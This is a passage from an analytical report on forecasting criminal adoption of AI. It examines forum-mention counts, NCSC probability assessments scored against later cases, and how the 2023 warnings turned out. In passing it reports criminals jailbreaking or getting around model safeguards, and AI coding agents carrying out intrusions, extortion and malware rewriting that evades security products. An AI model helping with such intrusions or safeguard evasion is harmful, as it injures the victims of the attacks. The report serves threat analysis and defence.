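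The logistic formula for an S-curve has one speed and one ceiling, but a police operation or a new safeguard can change both. Either can even make people stop using a technique, as when a jailbreak stops working. A forecaster could let the speed and ceiling vary over time, but almost any forecast would then fit the few years of data available.

### Why mentions are not adoption

For its *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025), the threat-intelligence company KELA counted mentions of malicious AI tools on criminals' forums and channels. These tools are products such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as chatbots without safeguards. Mentions rose from 1,632 in 2023 to 5,214 in 2024, an increase of about 220%, which KELA rounds to 200%. Mentions of jailbreaking rose by about half, from 2,747 to 4,167. KELA's Yael Kishon described "a seismic shift in the cyber threat landscape", according to SiliconANGLE's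 *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025).

Part of the rise may be due to timing, because sellers began to promote WormGPT and its best-known rival only in July 2023. If nearly all the mentions in 2023 fell in the second half of the year, the monthly rate rose from about 270 to about 435, or 60%. Even that figure overstates what anyone can infer about use, because a mention can be an advertisement, a request for a free copy, a link to a news story or a warning about a fraud. KELA reports that many of the tools were scams, and that a ransomware group publicly mocked someone for selling a fake WormGPT.

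The count is also not given as a share of all posts, so it would have risen if KELA monitored more channels in 2024 or criminals simply posted more, even with no change in interest. Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of such products decline in their archive from early 2024, the year KELA's count tripled. Both findings may be right, since the two datasets cover different sites, but in that case neither reliably represents cybercriminals in general.

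People sometimes talk less about a technique because it works. Discussion of generating website articles with AI peaked early in the CrimeBB data and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think people shared tips while they were learning and stopped once the method became routine. If they are right, a forecaster who used mentions to measure use would have wrongly concluded that use was falling.

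Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that Dupont has suggested measuring the share of goods and services on criminal markets whose sellers claim to use AI. This would be a better measure because it accounts for changes in the size of the market, but sellers lie, so it would still measure marketing more directly than use. Researchers at the security company Sophos found the same problem with what criminals say about themselves, noting in *AI in the underground* that many claims about AI-built malicious software remain unvalidated. Sophos sells protection against such software, so it had little reason to play the threat down.

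### Closed groups, silence and old data

Evidence from forums misses criminals who don't post. Lusthaus (2025) describes cybercrime as a serious industry with managers, coders and groups that resemble firms. His examples include DarkSide and REvil, whose ransomware attacks in 2021 hit the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya. Groups like these can hire people and test tools in private. Hughes and colleagues accept that they cannot see into invitation-only groups, but they reply that useful methods leak. They argue that if AI were transforming the closed groups, somebody would by now be selling guides, tools or services on the open forums, as happened with earlier techniques.

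That inference is reasonable for methods that earn more when sold than when kept, but less convincing for a group that makes millions from a few large thefts. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report were using agents to steal data in roughly the months that the 2026 update covers, and the forum data showed no change on that scale. The vetted forums in Dupont and colleagues' study supply some of the missing evidence, but only up to July 2025. The forum studies could be right about nearly all cybercriminals and still miss the few who account for much of the harm.

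Successful users also have a reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues answer that members gain status and customers by showing off methods that work, and that members did discuss AI freely where it was helping them, in bot-running and romance fraud. But those trades are crowded and have thin profits, so selling a guide may pay better than following it. Someone with a reliable way to automate break-ins would lose far more by sharing it. The reply supports the findings for 2023 to 2025 better than those for 2026, because if AI had been making many people rich, three years of silence would be much harder to explain than six months.

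The age of the data is a bigger problem. Dupont and colleagues stopped collecting data before Anthropic published its first case of an agent-assisted extortion campaign. The full reading by Hughes and colleagues ends in December 2025, and even their update ends before the autumn of 2026, when Google's analysts thought criminals' use of agents had changed markedly. Hughes and colleagues also support what forum users said about coding assistants with a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. Those developers were using tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

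Criminologists can fairly reply that criminals must still find victims, avoid bans and launder money, and that none of this gets easier when a model solves harder programming problems. But they also found that users had to catch the model's mistakes, and that obstacle shrinks as models improve. Safeguards on commercial products also protect less as open-weight models get better.

Their own account of cybercrime also gives a reason to expect faster change. Hughes and colleagues call the automation of dull logistical work a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. Collier and Clayton write that the few operators who can automate such work gain a huge advantage over the rest. AI agents might do this work well, and it requires no new kind of attack. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents for it through 2025, but they found some in 2026. If agents become reliable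 at running servers, answering customers and replacing banned accounts, criminals could bring about the upper scenario by greatly expanding their operations with the same old techniques.

### Expectations for 2027

Neither group of researchers gives a dated forecast with numbers, but their findings imply several. Nearly every cybercriminal who writes code should be using an AI assistant by the end of 2027. The share of attacks that count as AI-enabled would rise sharply, but losses would not rise comparably. Beginners would still mostly buy or copy ready-made tools. Agents would first become common for running bots, fake accounts and servers. Only skilled groups would use agents to carry out intrusions, and these would remain a small part of ordinary extortion cases.

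On this view, the harm from AI would come mainly from high-volume fraud and harassment. Some would also come from attacks in which the criminal used no AI. Collier said in the University of Edinburgh's announcement that the immediate danger came from companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could then attack "with little effort or skill". Hughes and colleagues also suggest that AI may affect cybercrime most through unemployment, if programmers who lose their jobs turn to fraud. Neither effect would appear in a count of AI-enabled attacks.

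A working market for AI intrusion agents would be strong evidence against this view. If criminals in 2027 can rent such an agent on an open forum, and buyers without technical skills rent it again and report using it in real thefts, then criminals will have overcome the barriers that have so far limited them to using AI for ordinary tasks. Advertisements alone would not be enough, since sellers have made similar promises since 2023.

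## The view of British intelligence: existing methods made steadily stronger

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps British organisations defend their networks. Since January 2024 it has published three assessments of how AI will help attackers, each looking roughly two years ahead. Its analysts expect AI to improve the methods attackers already use. They expect the gains to vary by attacker and by stage of attack, and to arrive regularly enough to forecast. They expect more harm than most criminologists do, but have been slower than Anthropic to expect AI to run whole intrusions.

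Unlike the AI companies and the criminologists, the NCSC states how probable it thinks most of its forecasts are, and it has done so for long enough that some of the forecast periods have ended.

### The probability yardstick

The agency's probability terms come from a scale in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets standards for British intelligence analysts and maintains the scale for the whole government.

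| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates a 22% chance has to round it up or down. "Realistic possibility" is easy to misread, because it means slightly less likely than not.

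A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If the NCSC calls ten events "unlikely", about three should happen. Scoring its probabilities properly would require dozens of judgements with clear yes-or-no outcomes, more than the three assessments contain. A cruder but feasible test is to check whether each expected thing happened.

### January 2024: who would gain, and at which step

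The main forecast in the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (24 January 2024) is a table of the uplift that AI would give three classes of attacker over two years. The NCSC ranked uplift, from lowest to highest, as minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant, so "uplift" alone means more than "moderate uplift". In the version here, the last column compares the forecast with public evidence about the period up to January 2026.

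| Step | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift | Use borne out, amounts undecidable |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base | Use borne out, amounts undecidable |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base | Undecidable |
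| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None | Not borne out for the leading attackers |
| Exfiltration (taking data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift | Borne out for skilled attackers, undecidable for novices |

Attackers did use AI for reconnaissance (researching a target), as in the extortion case in Anthropic's August 2025 report. The NCSC also expected novices to gain more from this than states would, but no public record compares their gains.

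Google reported in November 2025 that sellers in criminal forums advertised almost every notable AI tool as able to help with phishing. Hughes and colleagues found people using chatbots for romance fraud before the end of that year. Both findings are evidence of use, but neither measures how much more the fraudsters earned, so the claim of "significant uplift" remains untested.

The row on tools is the hardest to score. Anthropic described people with few technical skills developing ransomware in 2025, which fits the forecast of a moderate gain for novices. But Hughes and colleagues, who studied forum posts up to December 2025, found that beginners struggled to get working code at all. The forecast of a minimal gain for organised crime held for the two years, but only just, because in May 2026 Google reported the first criminal zero-day exploit developed with AI. For leading states, the table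 gives a probability instead of an amount of gain. Russia's APT28 used malware that queried an AI model in June 2025, but outsiders don't know whether it worked better than ordinary malware would have.

The table also fits poorly with the text around it. The NCSC wrote that any gain in malware, exploits and lateral movement would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable, yet the table shows novices gaining more in tools than organised criminals. Perhaps the analysts meant that novices would gain by buying tools that capable groups had built with AI, without using a model themselves. The analysts did expect such a trade to develop.

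The forecast for lateral movement was too low. The extortionist and the state group GTG-1002 had both used AI for this step by September 2025. If the table describes attackers in general, its forecast is easier to defend for the typical criminal, because few of the banned accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues used Claude for lateral movement. That defence doesn't apply to the column for highly capable states, which by definition describes the leading attackers.

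The NCSC's most accurate prediction was about exfiltration. It said AI would help attackers identify valuable data by summarising it quickly, and the extortionist used Claude Code in much this way.

### Advanced uses and the assumption of no breakthrough

In the same assessment, the NCSC judged it "unlikely" that attackers would achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025. This was right as far as the public record shows, since APT28's malware and the first agent-assisted intrusions all date from mid-2025 or later. But the NCSC did not define "more advanced" and gave only one example, advanced malware generation, so readers could disagree about which uses qualify.

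Its explanation of what held attackers back has held up less well. The analysts thought that sophisticated uses would "highly likely" stay with attackers who had expertise, money and good training data, such as a state with a large collection of malware to train a model on. But the extortionist and GTG-1002 both used a commercial coding assistant that Anthropic had already trained. The NCSC had called it a realistic possibility that the barriers would matter less as better models spread. Even so, watching for states building their own models would not have helped a reader in 2024 anticipate these attacks.

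The forecast also explicitly assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. The glossary defines transformative AI as a system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. Coding agents improved enormously in 2025, but few people would say that they met this definition by January 2026. The assumption therefore held, so it does not excuse the forecast's error on lateral movement.

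The NCSC did well to state its assumption that there would be no breakthrough, because readers then knew what the forecast depended on. But it gave no test for whether a breakthrough had happened, so someone who wanted to excuse a failed judgement could point to coding agents and say the forecast no longer applied.

### May 2025: people in the loop

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dated 7 May 2025, begins with a partial check on the earlier table. It says attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI for reconnaissance, vulnerability research, exploit development, social engineering, basic malware and processing stolen data. The list did not include lateral movement, and the extortion campaign became public three months later.

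Several of its forecasts can be checked against cases from the following eighteen months.

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Term | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI more | Highly likely | Borne out: Hughes and colleagues saw forum users take up Claude for coding in large numbers from January 2026 |
| Skilled attackers use AI-enabled automation to avoid detection and work at scale | Highly likely | Borne out: in September 2026 Anthropic described a Russian group whose agents rewrote malware until security products missed it |
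| Skilled criminals get around safeguards in order to sell AI-enabled tools as a service | Highly likely | Not borne out by July 2026: people on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied had trouble selling what they built |
| AI improves zero-day discovery and exploitation for attackers able to adapt or build models | Highly likely | Undecidable: the exploit that Google reported in May 2026 fits, but its code doesn't reveal what kind of model the criminals had |
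| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Depends on what "in the loop" means |

The NCSC's judgement on full automation is the most important of these, because it contradicts those who think AI already runs attacks. The NCSC wrote that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." Whether that judgement holds depends on what those actors have to do.

If the NCSC's forecast requires only that a person choose the target, it has held so far, because people chose the targets in the GTG-1002 campaign and in the suspected ShinyHunters thefts. But this reading makes the forecast very hard to disprove, since only software that picked its own victims could prove it wrong. The NCSC would still be right if a gang chose a target and software then stole the database without further human help.

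The record is mixed on whether a person has to direct or approve steps during the attack. GTG-1002's operators approved three steps, which supports the NCSC's view. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates typically gave the AI a general goal and let it work until it finished. In Google's cloud case from the second quarter of 2026, the agents needed only one prompt and some prepared instructions. Taiwan's digital ministry described an attack in July 2026 as nearly autonomous, so a person may have made a decision at some point.

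This second reading seems closer to what the analysts meant. They wrote of attackers automating "elements of the attack chain" and of "human-machine teaming", which suggests that people take part during the attack. On that reading, the forecast was right for 2025 but looked doubtful by mid-2026.

The NCSC's supporters can still reply that the forecast was about *advanced* attacks. Stealing passwords from cloud systems may not qualify, however little human help it takes. The forecast's wording is also ambiguous in two other places. The NCSC called the "development" of such attacks unlikely, so a successful laboratory test might refute the judgement without any crime taking place. And "to 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year, a difference of twelve months in a field that changes within weeks. Even a clear counterexample would be only limited evidence against the agency's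 judgement, since it gave the event a 25–35% chance.

The NCSC also expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. The forecast about vulnerability research has come true for defenders. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Later that month, however, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

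### November 2026: the forecast to 2028

The latest assessment is the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published alongside the agency's annual review. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) summarises its main expectation, that attackers will use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques and will not usually hand entire attacks to autonomous systems. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency.

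The review also contains two forecasts for 2028, which Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*. It is "highly likely" that by then China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations, and that attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure, which includes hospitals, electricity, water and finance.

The ransomware judgement is more specific than anything in the earlier assessments. A few months before, Horne had given a related forecast in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The ransomware judgement requires only one successful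 attack, far less than exploitation at scale, so the change from "likely" to "highly likely" doesn't show that the analysts became more confident.

As evidence that familiar methods still dominate, the NCSC reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations started in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services. This is good evidence that attackers have not found new ways in, but little evidence of how much they use AI. An email written by a model is still phishing, and an agent that logs in with a stolen password is still misusing a valid account, so Anthropic and the criminologists could both accept the figure.

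Some of the agency's public language is stronger than its graded judgements or falls outside the yardstick. Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, but "real prospect" isn't one of the yardstick's seven phrases. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, describes Britain as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and gives no probability. The Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), has "will face" in the headline and "will likely face" in the first sentence. A reader could conclude that the chance was about 65%, about 85% or 100%.

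### What changed between the assessments

All three assessments share the idea that AI strengthens existing methods. Much of the rest has moved.

In 2024 the analysts expected the largest gains in social engineering, but by 2025 they had put vulnerability research and exploit development first. In November 2026 Horne stressed old, unpatched weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit at great scale. According to the ABC News story, the agency thought this more likely than the discovery of new vulnerabilities.

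The main barrier to serious misuse, which was training data in 2024, has also changed. In 2025 the NCSC still thought that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI. But it expected most other groups to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models, and criminals to try to get around safeguards.

Only the first assessment assumed there would be no breakthrough. In 2025, the NCSC instead warned that "technical surprise is likely". If "likely" has its yardstick meaning here, the analysts saw a 55–75% chance of such a surprise. The warning is candid, but it makes the other probabilities harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether those probabilities already allow for surprises. The 2025 assessment also has no table of attackers and steps, so readers can't track a forecast such as "minimal uplift in lateral movement" from one edition to the next.

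In December 2026, a month after the latest assessment, the agency published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. What attackers do could still change steadily, at least for a while, after a step change in what models can do. But the title should make forecasters less comfortable relying on steady improvement.

### Why "almost certainly increase" is hard to fail

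The first key judgement in the 2024 assessment was that, within two years, AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks both more numerous and more damaging. The first key judgement in the 2025 assessment was similar, but used the words "frequency and intensity" instead of "volume" and "impact". Neither judgement specifies the size of the increase, so a single additional attack would technically count.

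The larger problem is that the judgement concerns what AI adds to the total, and nobody can observe the same two years without AI. AI may have caused a rise in attacks, but even if attacks fall, they might have fallen further without it. In 2024 the NCSC also noted that defenders' use of AI would offset some of the effect, and that nobody yet understood how much. A fall could therefore mean that AI had helped defenders more than attackers.

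The judgement rules out little, as the NCSC's own incident counts show. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, cites 429 incidents in the NCSC's annual review for 2025, of which 204 were nationally significant. The review for 2026, which covers the year to the end of August, reports 337 incidents that needed the agency's support, of which 80 were nationally significant. On the face of it, the total fell by 21% and the number of nationally significant incidents by 61%.

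The drop probably overstates any real improvement. Horne said in April 2026 that the number of incidents was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, which is hard to reconcile with a drop that large. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents or which ones it takes on, and victims report only some attacks to it. Still, many people would have taken a 61% rise as confirmation.

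The NCSC suggested a test in 2024, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. But attacks can also increase because of a war, a rise in the price of cryptocurrency or a flaw in popular software. Anyone who treats a rise in attacks as evidence for the judgement should also treat a fall as at least weak evidence against it.

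By the end of 2024, the NCSC was presenting its January forecast as fact. Its annual review for that year, NCSC (2024), describes criminals "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks", in almost the same words as the forecast.

### A version that could be scored

The ransomware judgement for 2028 is easier to fix, because such an attack either happens or it doesn't. But the term "AI-powered malware" is ambiguous, since it could mean malware written with a coding assistant or malware that queries a model while it runs.

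Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026. It also reports that states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on this infrastructure over the past year. If that share applies to the 200 incidents, about 50 came from criminals and others, or ten a month. At that rate, there would be roughly 260 such incidents between November 2026 and the end of 2028.

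If ransomware attacks with AI-powered malware happen independently of one another and their expected number is λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). "Highly likely", or 80–90%, then corresponds to a λ between 1.6 and 2.3, which is between six and nine of every thousand non-state incidents.

If malware written with an assistant counts, the NCSC's 80–90% looks far too low. Suppose that one in twenty of the 260 incidents involved ransomware, and that half of those attackers had used an assistant to write it. We would expect six or seven such attacks, and the chance of none would be well under 1%. If the malware has to consult a model while it runs, 80–90% looks high, because Google had found only a few such programs in real operations by late 2025. The NCSC could have meant either kind of malware.

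A version that could be scored might read:

There is an 85% chance that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, ransomware will interrupt a service run by a British critical infrastructure operator, and that the NCSC or the operator will publicly confirm that the malware sent requests to an AI model while it ran.

This version specifies the dates, the kind of malware, the harm and who judges the outcome. It keeps the middle of the agency's range, but the agency's analysts might well choose a lower number if they had to defend a forecast of such a narrow event. An attack that nobody confirmed would count against the forecast, so the result would depend partly on how well investigators can detect this kind of malware.

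### Written for decisions, from secret sources

The NCSC's way of writing suits its stated purpose, which is to provide judgements that "inform policy decision making" and improve the country's cyber security. A hospital manager deciding whether to replace old equipment needs to know which risks are growing and roughly how sure the experts are, but the exact definition of AI-powered malware would not change the decision.

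A warning can also prevent the attacks it forecasts. If the manager replaces the equipment and no attack succeeds, the forecast will have been wrong even though the agency did its job. An agency that issues warnings also has more to lose from missing a serious attack than from warning about one that never comes, which probably leads it to word its warnings more strongly.

The other reason is that some of the evidence is secret. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with material from industry, academic work and public sources. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment, he said, "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The analysts may know of cases that never appear in company reports or on criminal forums, so their judgements deserve some weight where public evidence is thin. But readers can't check which judgements rest on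 secret evidence and which rest on the public reports from Anthropic and Google.

The NCSC could still score its forecasts without revealing secret sources. It could write precise versions of the forecasts, check them internally against classified evidence, and publish only how often the events in each category happened.

Horne says that most of the nationally significant incidents the agency handles originate with states. Its intelligence is therefore better suited to judging what the most capable attackers are doing than how an ordinary fraudster or a small extortion gang will use AI in 2027.

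## How the warnings of 2023 turned out

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, security companies were publishing forecasts of what criminals would do with it, and police forces and governments followed in 2023. The NCSC's assessment of January 2024 came at the end of this wave. Three years on, we have enough evidence to check most of these forecasts, at least roughly.

### What people predicted

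The earliest warnings were about people who can't program. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, describes three examples of criminals using ChatGPT to write code. Check Point thought it was "only a matter of time" before more sophisticated attackers made better use of AI, but "too early to decide" whether ChatGPT would become a favourite criminal tool. Four days later, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023) that the code wasn't very good but gave "less skilled hackers—script kiddies—new capabilities". Script kiddies are people who run other people's tools without understanding them. On 26 January, Recorded Future judged in *I, Chatbot* (2023) that states' possible uses of ChatGPT were "not as immediate threats as those posed by cybercriminals".

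BlackBerry, by then a security company, commissioned a survey of 1,500 IT decision makers that month. According to BlackBerry's *ChatGPT May Already Be Used in Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023), 51% expected "a successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT within the year". BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023) added that 78% expected one within two years. The most common worry was more believable phishing emails. BlackBerry's technology chief also expected hackers to use ChatGPT to write "better Mutable malware", which changes its own code.

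Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), dated 27 March, was based on workshops with the agency's own specialists. They thought that "dark LLMs", language models without safeguards, "may become a key criminal business model of the future", and that people would be able to commit crimes with "no necessary prior knowledge". In April the threat-intelligence firm Cybersixgill said that generative AI was lowering the barrier to cybercrime (SiliconANGLE, *Report finds generative AI is lowering the barrier of entry to cybercrime*, 2023). Cybersixgill drew on material collected in 2022, and ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year.

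Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, predicted in 2023 that AI would "decrease the need to recruit new members" in criminal gangs. It also thought malware might change its behaviour to suit the machine it was on. On a call with journalists in late July, FBI officials said that criminals were using AI for malware, phishing and other scams, and that "these trends will increase", according to Tom's Guide's *FBI just issued new warning over AI malware attacks*. But CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public* reported from the same call that the largest part of what the FBI had seen was traditional crime with better tools, such as fake ransom calls to families and frauds on the elderly.

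The UK government published the most careful forecasts in October, in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which uses the same probability yardstick as the NCSC. The government thought AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", a chance of 25–35%. It judged criminals "highly likely" to adopt the technology at the same pace as everyone else, and "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with it. But it said AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks that had been beyond them.

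### The sceptics of the same year

In *Hype vs. Reality*, an August 2023 study for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that AI was not disrupting the criminal underground the way it was disrupting industry. Criminals mostly wanted ways around ChatGPT's safeguards. The researchers expected cloned voices to take off "a lot sooner than video deepfakes", because no criminal business could yet pay for a fully convincing fake video.

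On 17 August 2023, Mandiant analysts Cantos, Riddell and Revelli wrote in *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* that threat actors' adoption of generative AI was limited and "may remain so in the near term". Their colleague Sandra Joyce said that, as far as Mandiant knew, it had not responded to any incident in which AI had played "even a minor role", according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Defenders Lead the AI Arms Race for Now*.

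Sophos studied four criminal forums later in 2023 for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*. On two of them, it counted fewer than 100 posts about AI, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. It found that real-world uses of AI "remain aspirational for the most part". The administrator of XSS, a prominent Russian-language forum, had set up a chatbot for members, but it ran on an OpenAI model and refused to help them write malware.

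Check Point, Recorded Future, BlackBerry, Cybersixgill and Cisco all sold security products or threat intelligence. Europol, the FBI and the British government did not, though public agencies also need budgets. BlackBerry's commercial motive is a fair reason to discount its survey, since the same press release reports that 82% of respondents planned to buy AI-driven security. But Trend Micro, Sophos and Mandiant were sceptical, and they sold security too, so selling it can't explain why some organisations were more worried than others.

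### What happened, technique by technique

The table gives the highest adoption stage that financially motivated criminals had reached, on public evidence. It dates each attack by when it happened, if known. One good case is enough for "confirmed", so a confirmed technique was not necessarily common.

| Technique | Forecast in 2023 | First well-documented criminal case | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
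|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better phishing and fraud text | February (BlackBerry), March (Europol) | Love GPT, a dating-fraud tool, 2023 | Confirmed | Routine | Routine |
| Voice impersonation | July (FBI), August (Sancho and Ciancaglini) | Theft of over $240,000 from a British energy company, by 2020 | Confirmed | Confirmed, share unknown | Confirmed, share unknown |
| Video impersonation | August, as slower than voice (Sancho and Ciancaglini) | Theft of about $25 million from Arup, early 2024 | Confirmed | Confirmed, share unknown | Confirmed, share unknown |
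| Malware written by novices | January (Check Point Research, Schneier), March (Europol) | Ransomware built by people with few skills, reported August 2025 | Tried | Tried | Tried widely, with mixed results |
| Malware that rewrites itself | February (BlackBerry), mid-2023 (Cisco Talos) | None | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Not confirmed among criminals |
| Automated intrusion | October, as unlikely by 2025 (UK government) | Extortion of at least 17 organisations, summer 2025 | Demonstrated | Confirmed | Confirmed in several cases, not shown to be routine |

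Criminals began using AI to write text almost at once. Sancho and Ciancaglini found that on 17 April 2023, three weeks after Europol's report, the seller of a spam program called GoMailPro announced that it could now draft emails with ChatGPT. In the same year the antivirus company Avast discovered Love GPT, which used ChatGPT to keep up conversations on at least 13 dating services, according to a 2024 review by Roman Reznikov, an analyst at the Russian security company Positive Technologies. Calling this use of AI "routine" rather than only "confirmed" is a judgement, since a finished email seldom shows whether AI wrote it. But by late 2025 the sellers of nearly every notable AI tool on criminal forums promised that it would help with phishing, so "routine" seems safe, whatever share of email is written with AI.

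It is less clear that the text became more persuasive. In October 2023 IBM compared a phishing email written by AI with one written by a team of specialists. The specialists' email worked better, but it took them about 16 hours, while the AI took five minutes. For a criminal who sends millions of messages, the time saved may more than make up for the weaker email. The early gain was therefore mostly in time, whereas many of the warnings had stressed quality.

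Two widely repeated figures from security companies add little. Darktrace reported a 135% rise in "novel social engineering" in the first two months of 2023, according to ITPro's *Mandiant says generative AI will empower new breed of information operations*, and SlashNext later reported a 1,265% increase in phishing emails. Both companies sell email protection. More importantly, a rise in phishing after ChatGPT's release doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the emails, and Reznikov calls mass generation only one potential reason for the increase.

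Criminals were already cloning voices when the forecasters predicted they would. Cisco Talos cites the theft from the British energy company, in which criminals cloned a chief executive's voice more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Cantos and colleagues mention a Canadian couple who lost $21,000 to a caller with their son's voice, a case reported in March 2023. Victims' complaints can't show how much further the technique has spread.

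Video came sooner than Trend Micro expected. Mandiant had already seen evidence of criminals using manipulated video in business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a video conference in which an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, saw faked versions of colleagues and then transferred about $25 million. Sancho and Ciancaglini were right that voice would come first. Their argument about cost looks weaker, since $25 million would cover the cost of a lot of video editing. But they had said that criminals lacked a *repeatable* business, and one theft doesn't disprove that.

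Malware by novices has stayed at "tried" for three years. In 2023, Sophos saw forum users sharing AI-written programs for recording keystrokes and stealing data, but none were novel or sophisticated. The ransomware that Anthropic reported in August 2025 was a real advance, but Anthropic found its makers through their accounts, and newcomers on open forums were still struggling in the first half of 2026.

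The forecast of self-rewriting malware is the clearest miss so far. SIDN's *Internet crooks and hackers using AI to aid malicious activities* notes that several security companies built demonstrations in 2023. Malware that disguises itself by changing its code has existed without AI since about 1990. APT28's malware queried a model while it ran, but APT28 is a state group. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report, comes closest to the forecast, but its agents rewrote malware from the attackers' side, not from inside the malware. An attacker who can do that has little reason to put a model into the malware, where defenders might notice its traffic. The forecasters may have been right that attackers would use AI to disguise malware by rewriting it, but wrong that the malware would rewrite itself.

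Automated intrusion moved quickly from demonstration to crime. In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois showed that agents running on GPT-4 could exploit real software flaws. That same year, Reznikov wrote that "no attack has been fully attributed to artificial intelligence". The extortion campaign that used Claude Code followed in the summer of 2025.

### The two forecasts with deadlines

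Only BlackBerry and the British government gave time frames for their predictions. The attack that BlackBerry's respondents expected within a year was due by about January 2024, and the one they expected within two years was due by January 2025. Whether they were right depends on what counts as a cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT". Love GPT probably met both deadlines if dating fraud counts, but there is no good public example from either period of a break-in that investigators blamed on ChatGPT. The survey also doesn't give a probability. The 51% figure is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, and it doesn't measure how strongly each of them believed it.

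The same respondents were more accurate about foreign governments. About 71% thought governments were probably already using ChatGPT against other countries. In February 2024 OpenAI disclosed that several state-linked groups had used its products, and according to Reznikov, at least five had used them in 2023 to gather information from public sources. This doesn't prove that they had started by January 2023, when BlackBerry conducted its survey.

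The British paper's forecast covered about 18 months, to the spring of 2025. By then, there was no public case of fully automated hacking and no clear case of criminals using AI to create novel malware. The paper's forecast was also unusual in saying that criminals would adopt AI at the same pace as everyone else. Nobody had measured that pace by the spring of 2025, but Sancho and Ciancaglini had already observed in August 2023 that ChatGPT had the same impact among cybercriminals as among legitimate coders.

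Of these judgements, the near-certain one about less sophisticated attackers has the weakest support. By spring 2025 there was little public evidence of unsophisticated people carrying out attacks they could not have managed before, although voice fraud by people with no technical skill qualifies on a generous reading. Some experts already doubted in October 2023 that the technology would develop as the paper expected, according to the BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns*, and a 95% probability made almost no allowance for their doubts.

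### WormGPT and FraudGPT

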